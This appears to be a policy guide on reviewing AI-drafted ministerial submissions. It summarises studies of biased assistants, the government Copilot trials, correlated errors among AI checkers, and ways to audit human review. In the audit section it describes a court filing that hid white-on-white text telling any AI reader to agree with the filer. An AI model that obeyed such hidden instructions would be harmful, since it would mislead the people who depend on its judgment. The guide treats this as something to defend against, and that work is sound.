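### How suggestions change the writer's mind

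Researchers have tested, mostly on members of the public, whether people who write with a slanted assistant come to share its view. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant suggested text favouring one side were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people writing without help, and more likely to agree with it in a survey afterwards.

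Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a similar shift in two later experiments with about 2,600 people, on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Warning participants about the bias before or after they wrote did not remove the effect, which is a problem for any department that relies on a banner reminding staff that AI can be biased.

In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025), 299 American Democrats and Republicans played a mayor dividing money between schools, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They made an allocation, discussed it with a language model and then made a final one. People who had talked to a politically slanted model shifted their allocations toward its political views, including those whose party leaned the other way.

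The researchers gave these models a deliberate slant, and few participants had expert knowledge or anything at stake. An official who has worked on electricity networks for ten years, and whose colleagues will argue with her, should be harder to sway, but it is unclear how much harder without a trial on officials. The experiments still suggest that the official responsible for a paper is a poor judge of its slant, because she may have absorbed it while writing.

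### Accepting what already seems right

Much of the older research on oversight concerns software that produces a score or a prediction. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee such software. He argued that research doesn't support the assumption behind these policies, that people can reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes and override it when they should. Worse, in his view, the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed tool and then blame the official who was supposed to catch the flaw. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

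Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested two ways oversight might fail, automation bias and selective adherence. In selective adherence, people follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. Participants in the Netherlands made decisions about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert.

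| Experiment | Participants | Did they trust the algorithm more than the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

Selective acceptance of advice appeared in the second experiment but not among the civil servants in the third, although people often cite this work as showing that officials accept advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this is because they ran the third experiment shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm had helped to brand thousands of families, many with migrant backgrounds, as benefit fraudsters. Dutch officials were then unusually alert to discrimination. If that explanation is right, the protection may fade as people forget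 the scandal. Alternatively, the effect may be weaker among officials.

The experiments contradict Green less than they first appear to. They compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert, and people can trust both too much. The second experiment suggests that a reviewer of the grid paper is most at risk of wrongly accepting the paragraph about speculative developers, because she already agrees with it, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But none of the three experiments tested long pieces of writing, and a stereotype about a person is different from a belief about energy policy.

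More recent trials have tested advice from language models, but not with policy officials. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnose written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. The researchers planted errors in the advice on half the cases for one group and gave the other group sound advice. The group that saw the errors scored about 73 per cent and the other about 85. The bad advice lowered the doctors' scores even though they had the expertise to reject it and their training had warned them that it might be wrong.

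A much larger trial had a more encouraging result. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, a legal assistant built on GPT-4, and six 90-minute lectures on its strengths and weaknesses and how to check its answers. The second received JudgeGPT and a general seminar on technology and law. The control group received only the seminar.

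The trained judges used JudgeGPT four times as much as the untrained ones. Districts with a moderate share of trained judges resolved 6.3 per cent more cases, while the rate of appeals fell slightly. A language model compared pairs of rulings and rated the trained judges' rulings better in 59 per cent of pairings, against 42 per cent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers validated the comparison.

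The Decoder doesn't report whether the judges became better at catching JudgeGPT's mistakes. They may have avoided more of them instead, since trained judges used it more to edit and summarise text and asked it fewer of the broad legal questions on which language models are most likely to invent an answer. That would also fit the result for the doctors, who couldn't choose which cases contained the errors. Training may change which tasks people give the software more than it improves their ability to spot false statements, but two trials in different professions aren't enough to establish this.

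### Reviewers who can't do the job

Some reviews fail because the reviewer can't tell what the AI contributed. The British Playbook tells officials to review and validate what AI produces, which, as AlgorithmWatch points out, assumes that they can identify it. By the time a grid submission reaches the second official, the owner may have rewritten the model's sentences but kept its structure. The second official then reads a paper in her colleague's style, with no sign that a language model chose the three options.

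The gap in review is wider when AI shapes a person's thinking and leaves no draft. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with AI chatbots to structure his thoughts. He asks for two or three more ideas, reflects and tries again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information rules, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements can be true if using a chatbot to think about policy doesn't count as official use, but then the ministry has no text to review and no record that there was any.

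Reviewers also lack time, and a team can respond by deciding openly what they should spend it on. The UK Department for Transport did this with its Consultation Analysis Tool, which sorts the public's free-text responses into themes. According to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*, the team assigned its scarce staff to check the themes the software proposed. Several language models then assign each response to a theme by majority vote. At the end, people question the analysis and choose quotations.

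Its developers, assessing their own tool, say that with this review the chance of finding every main theme approaches 100 per cent. They also found that the tool was systematically less accurate at assigning responses from certain demographic groups. A person who approves the list of themes would not see that error, because the software assigns responses to themes later. The minister could then read a complete list of themes with the wrong amount of support shown for each.

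There is less direct evidence about whether reviewers have the authority to act on the errors they find. A reviewer of an AI draft could be in the same position as the probation staff who saw the flaw in Transforming Rehabilitation but couldn't stop it. If the minister has already announced that stalled projects will lose their place in the queue, an official may then find that the supporting figure is wrong. She would have to send back a paper that several senior people want, over a number that most of them will never look at. She might reasonably decide to soften the sentence instead.

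### What the Copilot and Redbox trials measured

British departments have run several trials of AI assistants on their own staff, and these trials are the closest thing to evidence about how officials check AI output in everyday work. The most detailed account is the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department gave out 1,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot between October and December 2024, about 70 per cent of them to volunteers. Licence-holders kept a diary for a week, recording what they used the tool for, how much time it saved or lost, and how good the output was (Thomas, *Understanding the evaluation's role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*, 2025).

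The evaluators analysed 300 diaries, a response rate of 32 per cent. They asked whether Copilot had ever presented false or misleading information as fact. Of the respondents, 22 per cent said it had, 43 per cent said it hadn't and 11 per cent didn't know. Most of the others gave no answer. These figures cover only the errors people noticed, because someone who accepted a false statement would have answered "no", as would someone who never received one. People who used Copilot only to polish their own emails also reported few problems.

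In the diaries, staff recorded how long they spent checking, compared with doing the same task without Copilot. For emails, checking took less time in 51 per cent of cases. For written reports and briefings, the closest category to a submission, it took less time in 40 per cent of cases and more time in 25 per cent. The department can't tell from this whether the drafts needed less checking or staff trusted them more. It also can't tell from the published results how many outputs went unchecked, because they group people who did no checking with people who said the comparison didn't apply.

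In interviews, users generally said that they checked what Copilot gave them, but some admitted they were less thorough when they didn't plan to share the output. This is a problem when an official uses an unchecked private summary to decide which options belong in the submission, because the reviewer checks the submission but never sees the summary.

To test the diaries, researchers watched 11 people do short tasks on fictional material, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst scored the results out of 5 without knowing which involved Copilot.

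| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 4.0 | 2.5 | 12 min 37 sec | 41 min 34 sec |
| Writing an email | 4.3 | 4.0 | 7 min 30 sec | 7 min 43 sec |
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 min 1 sec | 20 min 33 sec |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 1.5 | 5.0 | 10 min 47 sec | 18 min 30 sec |

The Excel result is a reason to be cautious about the diaries. Diary-keepers thought that Copilot saved them 0.6 hours on each piece of data analysis, even after the evaluators adjusted for unused output and for tasks that people did only because they had the tool. But the people observed doing the Excel task took longer with Copilot and made more mistakes. The Department for Business and Trade concludes that self-reporting bias had only a small effect on its estimate of time savings, which is hard to reconcile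 with this result. However, only six people did the task, and the ones without Copilot may have been better at Excel.

The slide-making task is perhaps more worrying for a reviewer, because Copilot users finished much faster but their slides contained more errors. A manager who measured only time would have judged the result a success.

The Department for Business and Trade also tried Redbox, from December 2024 to March 2025. *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), published on 28 September 2026, about 18 months after the trial ended, covers the tool's benefits and challenges and what staff thought of AI. HeadTopics describes the findings as mixed, with time saved on research and time lost on data analysis. That matches what the observers saw with Copilot in Excel. The HeadTopics account is second-hand and doesn't report how many errors staff caught or missed.

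The Department for Work and Pensions ran a bigger trial of Copilot, with 3,549 staff over six months. Its report, *An evaluation of DWP's Microsoft Copilot 365 trial* (2026), presents the research as evidence on efficiency, job satisfaction and quality of work. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports that staff saved an average of 19 minutes a day and that 73 per cent said the quality of their output had improved. Staff who miss a mistake when they accept a draft can miss it again when they rate their own output.

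All these trials used models from 2024 and early 2025, which are now several generations behind. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes. That would help the minister, but it could make the reviewer's task harder, since people who have found nothing wrong in 50 drafts are unlikely to read the next one closely. A department can't learn from these trials which effect is larger.

### Comparing AI drafts with human ones

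Officials made mistakes and slanted their advice long before they had language models, so nobody should assume that a draft written without AI is sound. Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled earlier studies of medical journals, where authors and referees are supposed to check references carefully, and found that about 17 per cent of quotations did not accurately reflect the source. In the Copilot trial, the people who summarised two reports without AI took more than three times as long and scored lower for accuracy, though only two people were in that group.

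Staff also report little harm so far. *Back civil servants to 'rewire Whitehall', report urges*, from the FDA, the union for senior public servants, describes a survey of 2,067 civil servants carried out with the Fabian Society, a think tank. Only 3 per cent gave real examples of AI going wrong, while 56 per cent gave hypothetical ones. The Fabian Society takes this as a sign that the concerns come more from poor consultation and communication than from widespread harm.

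It may be right, but the survey has the same weakness as the Copilot diaries, because respondents can only report failures that somebody noticed. The 3 per cent would not include a false source that went unnoticed in a confidential submission, or the omission of an option that nobody thought of.

The counterargument is strongest for ordinary factual errors. It is weaker for invented sources, because an official may misquote a report but seldom makes one up, and a colleague can ask her where she read a claim. It is also weaker for omissions, because the official responsible for an AI draft often can't explain why something was left out.

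A fair trial would compare papers after review, because ministers read the reviewed versions. The energy department could give two similar groups of officials the same question, documents and deadline, and let one group use the approved assistant. Specialists would list the serious options beforehand. Each paper would then go through the department's normal review. Readers who didn't know whether the assistant had been used would count the false statements, the sources that don't support the text and the missing options. They would weight each error by how much it could change the decision, because ten misspelled company names matter less than one wrong cost. The time recorded for each paper should include all the checking.

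The trial would need many papers, partly to even out differences in skill and partly because the same error may recur across papers. Twelve officials working alone will probably each forget something different, but if all twelve start from the same model's draft, they may all forget the same regional option. Scoring the papers one at a time would then record twelve small omissions, even though the department had lost the option altogether.

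## Reviewing an AI-drafted policy paper

Official guidance usually tells officials to check what the AI wrote without explaining how. Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, try to fill that gap with guidelines they wrote for AlgorithmWatch in June 2026. A German edition followed in July, by Loi, Marsh and Helming (2026), *Orientierungshilfe Chatbots & demokratische Entscheidungsträger\*innen*. Adapted to a submission, their procedure has seven steps:

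1. Decide whether the AI could affect the paper's goals, options, trade-offs or recommendation.
2. Name an owner and a reviewer.
3. Write down the problem and the likely options before using the AI.
4. Trace the draft's claims to their sources.
5. Test the framing.
6. Record what the owner accepted, changed and rejected.
7. Have the reviewer approve the paper or return it.

The guidelines are a proposal, and no trial of them appears to have been published. Loi and colleagues say their next step is to get feedback from politicians and officials. In the research behind the guidelines, AlgorithmWatch asked whether documentation changes behaviour or just creates paperwork, and nobody has yet answered that for this procedure. The case for using it now is that each step gives the reviewer something she would otherwise lack, and the department can estimate the resources required.

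### Before using the AI

Helming and Marsh's first step, which should take a minute or two, is to ask whether the AI's output could affect the goal, whose interests count most, the account of causes and effects, the options and trade-offs, or the reasons for a recommendation. If it could, or the owner isn't sure, the rest of the procedure applies. Copying figures from a document into a table normally doesn't require the rest, although someone still has to check the figures. The owner should repeat this step if the use changes, for example when a table of traffic counts becomes the basis for a paragraph on what causes the traffic.

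The owner should be someone who does the work, because only that person knows why a suggestion went in. The reviewer can be a more senior colleague or a specialist in accountability for AI use. An AI specialist may know nothing about transport, so under the guidelines a subject expert should then review the paper too. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* adds that a reviewer needs enough seniority or organisational support to challenge both the tool's output and how colleagues use it.

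Helming and Marsh include the third step only in an invented scene at the Department for Transport. The minister wants less peak-hour congestion in city centres within five years and is open to proposals that balance different interests. Before using a chatbot, the official drafting the brief uses the department's existing papers to list the main groups affected, what each wants and where their interests conflict. He sends the list to his manager, who can later ask whether he or the chatbot made each change.

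It makes sense to add the problem and the likely options to that list. Suppose the official writes down five options: a charge for driving in the centre, more buses, a levy on workplace parking, night-time deliveries, and staggered starting times for schools and offices. If the AI draft has only the first three, the reviewer can see at once that two are missing and ask why. Without the list, she would have to think of those two herself.

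The list will have the same blind spots as the department, and an official who is new to the subject may write a poor list. Talking briefly with a specialist beforehand would help more than writing a longer list. The official can add good ideas from the AI afterwards and mark them as additions.

### Tracing claims to their sources

The owner first has to count the claims, since one sentence can hold several. In Helming and Marsh's example, the chatbot recommends congestion pricing, a charge for driving in busy areas, because it cuts peak traffic by 15 to 25 per cent, raises money for public transport and has the support of an economic consensus. Each of these three claims needs its own check. The claim of consensus is the easiest to overlook because it contains no number.

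To check a claim, the owner opens the source, finds the passage and compares the conditions it describes with those in the draft. A result from one city's first year doesn't support a statement about cities in general. In the scene, the manager sees from the source list that the proposals are based on international data and asks for evidence about the department's own cities.

Suppose the brief contains 40 factual claims and two are false. One is the 15 to 25 per cent range, which in this invented case the source gives only for a single city centre. The other is the year a tram line opened. The owner checks 10 claims at random.

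The sample misses both errors only if both are among the 30 unchecked claims. The chance of that is 30/40 × 29/39, or about 56 per cent, so the owner finds at least one false claim 44 per cent of the time. More checks improve the odds slowly:

| Claims checked | Chance of finding at least one false claim | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 6% |
| 20 | 76% | 24% |
| 31 | 95% | 60% |
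| 40 | 100% | 100% |

The owner would need to check 31 claims to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. If the draft had only one false claim, the owner would need to check 38, so sampling becomes less useful for finding errors as drafts improve. These figures also assume that the owner numbers the claims and uses a random number generator to pick which ones to check, rather than choosing those that look odd.

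Random sampling is also as likely to check the tram date as the traffic range, although only the range could change the minister's decision. The owner should therefore check every claim that, if false, might reasonably change that decision, and sample the rest. A reviewer who can't tell which claims those are probably lacks the expertise to review the paper, and Helming and Marsh list this inability as a warning sign.

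Suppose the recommendation in the congestion brief depends on eight of its 40 claims. The owner checks those eight and a random eight of the other 32. She is therefore certain to check the traffic range, which would have had only a 40 per cent chance of being checked if she had picked all 16 claims at random. When she finds that the range is wrong, she should check all the remaining claims, because one false claim is a reason to suspect the rest of the draft. In this case, she also finds the error in the tram date.

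### Three tests of framing

A brief can pass all 40 checks and still steer the minister by leaving out an option, because the checks cover only the claims it makes. The guidelines include three tests for such omissions.

The owner repeats the prompt with a different stated audience or concern to check whether the AI is fitting its answers to what the user seems to want. In the scene, the chatbot recommends congestion pricing when asked "What's the best approach to reducing urban traffic congestion?" When asked how to reduce congestion while limiting costs for low-income commuters, it recommends more public transport. "Best" meant most efficient in the first answer and fairest in the second. The officials then add each group's interests to the prompt in turn, ask for several ranked solutions with sources, and later ask for criticisms of their shortlist from each group's position.

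A model's answers vary by chance, so the owner should run the original prompt two or three times before changing anything. Otherwise she may mistake this variation for an effect of the audience. She should also change one thing at a time. If the recommendation changes with the audience, the test can't show which answer is right, and she has to ask the minister to choose between the underlying priorities. An unchanged recommendation is weaker evidence than it looks, because every version of the prompt may share an assumption. For instance, if she asks each time for ways to reduce traffic, she never questions whether the minister should care more about journey times.

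A prompt can be slanted even if it doesn't name an audience. Government Communications gives the example of a researcher who asks a tool to summarise findings that demonstrate a policy's positive impact, and gets a one-sided summary. The paper's owner can instead ask for the strongest evidence on both sides.

Changing the source label tests whether the AI has judged an argument by who made it. The owner submits the same text under different source names, then with no name, and asks what evidence would be needed to accept the claim. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an example from a study by Germani and Spitale. A model gave 85 per cent agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when no source was named, and none when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to agree with the Chinese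 government.

The source's name still matters for some claims. If a bus company cites its own unpublished passenger numbers, the paper's owner needs to know that the company has an interest in them. A sensible approach is to have the model assess the argument without seeing the source's name, and have a person judge the source.

The last test compares answers across users. When several officials get similar headings and recommendations from an AI, Helming and Marsh advise them to treat the similarity as a shared influence. The officials compare their prompts, look for shared assumptions, and try different settings, such as temperature, which controls how far the model departs from the most probable wording.

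Changing an AI model's settings may not add much variety to the policy options it suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which a single model's outputs were still similar after changes to the temperature and the prompt. It also cites Wenger and Kenett, who found that on creative tasks different models' answers resembled each other far more than people's answers did. Three officials will therefore probably get a more varied list if they each write down options before prompting than if they each adjust the temperature.

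### The use record and the reviewer's decision

The use record is a short note of what the AI contributed to a paper and what the owner checked, changed or rejected. The guidelines prescribe no template, but the note must answer three questions. The owner of the congestion brief might write:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did the AI contribute, and where did it influence the work? | Found 11 of the 19 sources; wrote the first draft of the background and options; put the road charge first |
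| What did we accept, and what did we doubt or use only as a starting point? | Accepted the structure and the bus costs; corrected the 15–25% traffic range and a tram date; deleted "economic consensus" because no source supported it |
| Did we consider other framings or options? | Asked again on behalf of low-income commuters, retailers and disabled travellers; buses then ranked above the charge for commuters; restored staggered hours from our first list; left out night deliveries because a separate review covers them |

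The owner attaches the first list, the prompts, the answers and the list of checked claims. She should save the conversation as she goes, because some tools delete it after a fixed period.

Helming and Marsh wrote mainly for people who type questions into a chatbot, and they warn that their examples may not fit agents. An agent asked to research congestion might write 30 search queries itself, so the owner would have no prompts of her own for those searches. The record should then include the agent's log of searches and the documents it opened. Without the log, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found no evidence on parking levies or never looked for any.

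The reviewer should read the minister's question and the first list before the draft, so that she can form her own view of what the paper should contain. She then compares the draft with the list, reads the use record and opens the sources for two or three of the most important claims herself. If the prompts, the checks or the changes are missing, she returns the paper without trying to reconstruct them. If they are all there but don't satisfy her, the owner repeats the checks and updates the record, and the department may need to appoint a different owner or reviewer.

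She also has to judge whether the owner's challenge made any difference. Even in the model example from Helming and Marsh's guidelines, where the manager finds a clear record of varied prompts, he thinks the chatbot may have influenced the initial shortlist too much. He plans to ask a group of experts for their own proposals before showing them the shortlist, so that they don't just react to it.

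### What the review costs

This time budget for the congestion brief is invented, but a department could replace each figure with its own:

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Write down the problem and likely options | 20 |
| Check eight claims that carry the recommendation, at 10 minutes each | 80 |
| Check eight others, at 5 minutes each | 40 |
| Test the framing | 40 |
| Write the use record | 15 |
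| Reviewer reads, checks and decides | 45 |
| Total | 240 |

Suppose the AI cuts the time for research and drafting from ten hours to five, and its draft takes four hours to review. A brief written without AI also needs some checking and a second reader, which might take 90 minutes. The AI draft therefore adds two and a half hours of review but still saves two and a half hours overall. If the owner finds an error and has to check the 24 claims she had not planned to check, the saving falls to half an hour.

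Government trials suggest that such large drafting gains are far from typical. The UK government reported that staff in its cross-government trial of Copilot saved an average of 26 minutes a day. According to Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report*, staff saved 24 minutes a day on drafting documents, and 17 per cent of respondents reported no saving. At that rate, an official would need more than six days to save as much time as the extra review of one brief takes.

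These averages include a lot of routine writing that the procedure would exempt, so they can't establish how much time AI saves on a ministerial brief. They do show that a department should subtract the time spent on review before counting the drafting time saved as a gain. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the Department for Business and Trade found time savings in its own trial but no evidence that they had improved productivity. That evaluation had no comparison group, so it can't establish whether the savings improved productivity.

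If AI drafting saves less time than the extra review takes, the team can write the paper itself and use the AI only to find documents. The team would still have to check that the search had not missed anything important, but it would know where its arguments came from.

### Stakes, reversibility and deadlines

Loi and colleagues say that the depth of checking should depend on the quality of the output and the weight of the decision. Quality is hard to use as a guide because the owner can't know it until she has checked the output, and fluent writing may make her think she already knows it. The weight of the decision is easier to judge beforehand. The department should also consider how hard the decision would be to reverse, since an undetected error does more harm the longer the decision stays in force.

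For three proposals on congestion, the review might vary like this:

| Proposal | How to undo it | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Survey drivers in one city | Run the survey again | Owner checks the main claims; reviewer reads the use record |
| Try a road charge in one city for six months | Switch it off, though some shops may have lost trade | The full four-hour procedure |
| Sign a 15-year contract for a national charging system | Pay to leave the contract and repeal the law | Check all 40 claims; have an analyst rebuild the main estimate without the AI; ask outside experts for options before they see the draft |

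A decision can be reversed in practice only if someone notices that it was wrong. The reoffending figures that would have tested Britain's probation reform took two years to arrive, and the contracts continued in the meantime. A paper that recommends a trial as a safe first step should therefore specify the measure that would be used to decide whether to end it, and the reviewer should check that the data will arrive in time. An announcement can also be harder to withdraw than the policy. If a minister names the city where a charge will be introduced, businesses there may act on the news the same day.

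Deadlines put the most pressure on review. Government Communications describes an invented analyst who has to write an urgent briefing on a policy she barely knows. She copies text from an AI tool and skims it for obvious errors. Colleagues are already citing the briefing when they discover that it is wrong. Helming and Marsh want teams to build checks into the timetable and not drop them under pressure. This is good advice for a paper due in two weeks but gives little help with one due in 90 minutes.

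When time is short, the owner should delete claims that the recommendation doesn't need before she shortens the review, since each deletion leaves less to check. For the congestion brief, she and a colleague could divide the eight main claims and check them in 40 minutes. She would then spend 10 minutes on the use record, leaving 30 for the reviewer and 10 for corrections. The minister would get one page with eight checked claims and a note that the team has not tested the framing.

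If even that is impossible, the paper should mark the unchecked claims and recommend only what the minister can safely decide without them. The minister could, for example, approve more work on a road charge that afternoon and leave the choice of city until the following week. The reviewer may have to tell the minister's private office that the full recommendation isn't ready, and will need support from managers when that happens.

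### Using AI as a checker

Having software review the draft can save time. The Department for Business and Trade already offers this in DBT Assist, the renamed successor to its version of Redbox. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes the tool's Submissions Checker, which checks the quality of ministerial submissions. A policy adviser called it "an independent pair of eyes" and praised how it challenged the clarity of arguments and the evidence behind them. The adviser also said it helped prevent papers from being returned for corrections.

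This is one user's opinion, and the department has given no figure for how many errors the tool finds or misses. Papers may be returned less often because they are better, or because officials have learned to remove whatever the next reader usually objects to while leaving in the weak assumptions. The department could test the tool on old submissions whose mistakes it now knows about.

The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which scrutinises the British government's assessments of the impact of new regulation, found AI very useful for searching hundreds of its past opinions and acceptable for first drafts of routine documents. AI could also check whether an assessment had followed the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising policies, but it couldn't judge whether the assumptions in a cost-benefit analysis were defensible in the policy context.

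For the congestion brief, a checker might correctly report that the analysis compares the road charge with doing nothing, as the method requires. But the benefits may still depend on drivers switching to buses in a city where the last bus leaves at seven. A model newer than those available when the committee wrote in December 2025 may well flag that assumption. An official would still have to check the city's timetable and ask residents to find out whether it holds.

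The committee wrote a master prompt to produce draft opinions in its style, and its main difficulty was setting how critical the AI should be. When the prompt was too critical, the AI objected to everything, and when it was too lenient, the AI missed real gaps. The useful range was narrow and depended on the quality of the analysis under review, so a setting that works for a weak paper may not suit a strong one. The committee has considered letting analysts across government submit their assessments to an AI before formal scrutiny, but worries that this would teach people to game the review process.

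A checking tool that raises many false alarms can still be worth using. Suppose it flags 70 per cent of false claims and 20 per cent of true ones. In a brief with 2 false claims and 38 true ones, it would flag about nine claims, including an average of 1.4 false ones. Checking nine claims at random would find an average of only 0.45 false ones. The owner can therefore use the flags to choose which of the less important claims to check first. The 31 unflagged claims would still contain an average of 0.6 errors, so she should check the claims that the recommendation depends on, flagged or not.

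### Why a second model may repeat the error

In Helming and Marsh's scene, a junior official suggests asking several chatbots about the most important claims to see whether their answers differ. This would be useful if they disagreed, because at least one answer must then be wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Different models make related mistakes, so several AI checkers are more likely to miss the same false claim than if their mistakes were unrelated. With unrelated mistakes, three checkers that each missed a fifth of false claims would all miss the same claim less than 1 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising,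 since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. However, the more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The grading model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate models because it marked down their right answers to questions it had got wrong.

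Those models are now old, but a test of recent ones had a similar result. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

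The researchers convert that correlation into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between them. Three judges at 0.56 give 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. The three models therefore provided little more independent information than one model would for estimating how often the judges are wrong. A majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, while a single model was right about 92 per cent of the time on average. The models did worse on a second set of 300 cases about safety, where the majority was right 68 per cent of the time and a single model averaged 71 per cent.

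Choosing between two answers is different from checking a policy claim against a report, so these figures don't apply to a policy submission. The cause of the correlated errors is also uncertain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of AI judge made correlated errors, including when the researchers used the suppliers' higher-tier models. The possible causes it suggests are shared training, overly literal reading, and disagreement among the human raters whose scores counted as correct.

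Another problem is that a policy team often gives the second model the same material as the first. If the search missed a report on staggered working hours, a checker that reads only the draft and its sources will miss it too, even if it was trained differently. The team can reduce this risk by giving the checker the claim and the full source without the draft's argument, and by running a separate search for evidence against the recommendation. Ordinary software can test whether a quotation appears word for word in the cited document. The owner still has to open the source for the traffic range herself.

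## Checking that the review was real

The file on a finished submission usually contains a use record, a list of checked claims and the reviewer's approval, but the owner and the reviewer could have produced all three without reading the draft properly. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 122 studies on accountability for language models, found that this research has no shared measures of accountability and that most tests of human oversight took place under simulated conditions. An auditor therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness.

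### What "human review" can mean

In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins argues that "human review" covers three separate safeguards: the reviewer can see what matters, she has a proper way to verify it, and her approval stays attached to the version that someone finally uses. Hopkins, a British public sector practitioner with a background in investigations and operational risk, illustrates each with a court case.

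In Elliott v New York Bariatric Group, a man without a lawyer put tiny white text on a white background in his court filings. Most of it was instructions for any AI system reading them to agree with him. The Connecticut court wasn't using AI to decide the filing, so the trick failed, but it showed that a person and a machine can receive different text from the same file. For the grid submission, the auditor needs a stored copy of what the model received, including the prompts, the retrieved passages and the text that software extracted from each file. He can compare the extracted text of a few files with the visible pages. He should also check what the reviewer had permission to open that day. If only the owner could read the Treasury's paper on compensation, the reviewer couldn't have checked the claims that came from it.

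In Arbuckle v Tanner, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. Hopkins points out that nobody found the problem by rereading the original transcripts. Evidence that a reviewer verified a draft is therefore a record of something outside it, such as a source she opened, a figure she recalculated or an email she sent to the regulator's economist. The auditor can repeat two or three of these checks.

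A qualified reader who looks only at the draft may miss its errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a filing that cited non-existent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on those cases in an order that an appeal court later vacated.

In JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found and removed fabricated authorities from an AI-generated draft. The uncorrected version reached the court anyway. If his account is true, better training in checking AI output wouldn't have helped.

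### Locking the approval to one version

Hopkins wants departments to tie each approval to a specific version. Software can do this with a fingerprint of the file:

1. When the reviewer approves the submission, the software calculates a fingerprint of the complete file, including the annexes. A standard method called SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and changing one digit in an annex produces a completely different result.
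2. The software stores the fingerprint, the reviewer's name and the time in a log that neither she nor the owner can edit.
3. When someone sends a file to the minister's private office, the software calculates its fingerprint again and blocks the file if the two don't match.
4. If the owner has changed the paper since the approval, the software shows the reviewer the changes. She approves or rejects them, and an approval creates a new fingerprint.

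The last step keeps the system usable. Officials correct submissions late at night, and if fixing a missing comma required a full second review, they would soon look for a way round the lock. Converting a document to PDF also changes the fingerprint, so the reviewer should approve the PDF. If a paper links to a live spreadsheet, the figures can change while the file stays the same, so the paper should contain a fixed copy of the figures.

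To test the lock, the auditor should take ten files as the private office received them, calculate their fingerprints and look for matching approvals. If he started from the team's list of approved papers, he would miss any paper sent to the office without approval. He should also ask what the minister read. A private secretary may put a half-page summary on top of the submission, and a busy minister may read nothing else. The department has to review and lock that summary too, because the approval of the submission doesn't cover it.

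### The usual signals and how they mislead

The easiest signal to collect is how long a reviewer had the submission open. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word submission takes 20 minutes to read, so a reviewer who had it open for four minutes probably didn't read it. One who had it open for an hour may have read it carefully or been doing something else, so a long time doesn't establish that a review took place. A short time can also mislead, because the reviewer may have read a printed copy.

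Software can also count the edits between the AI draft and the final paper, but many may only change punctuation, so the auditor should count only those that changed a claim, an option or the recommendation. A real review can produce no such edits if the draft was good. If a reviewer phones the owner and persuades them to correct a figure, the edit appears under the owner's name.

The rejection rate is harder to interpret than it looks. If nobody returns a sound paper by mistake:

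rejection rate = share of papers with a serious flaw × share of those papers that reviewers catch

Suppose reviewers reject 2 papers in every 100. It may be that 2 per cent of the system's papers are flawed and the reviewers catch them all, or that 10 per cent are flawed and the reviewers catch only a fifth of them. The auditor can't tell which is true without a separate estimate of what share of flawed papers reviewers catch.

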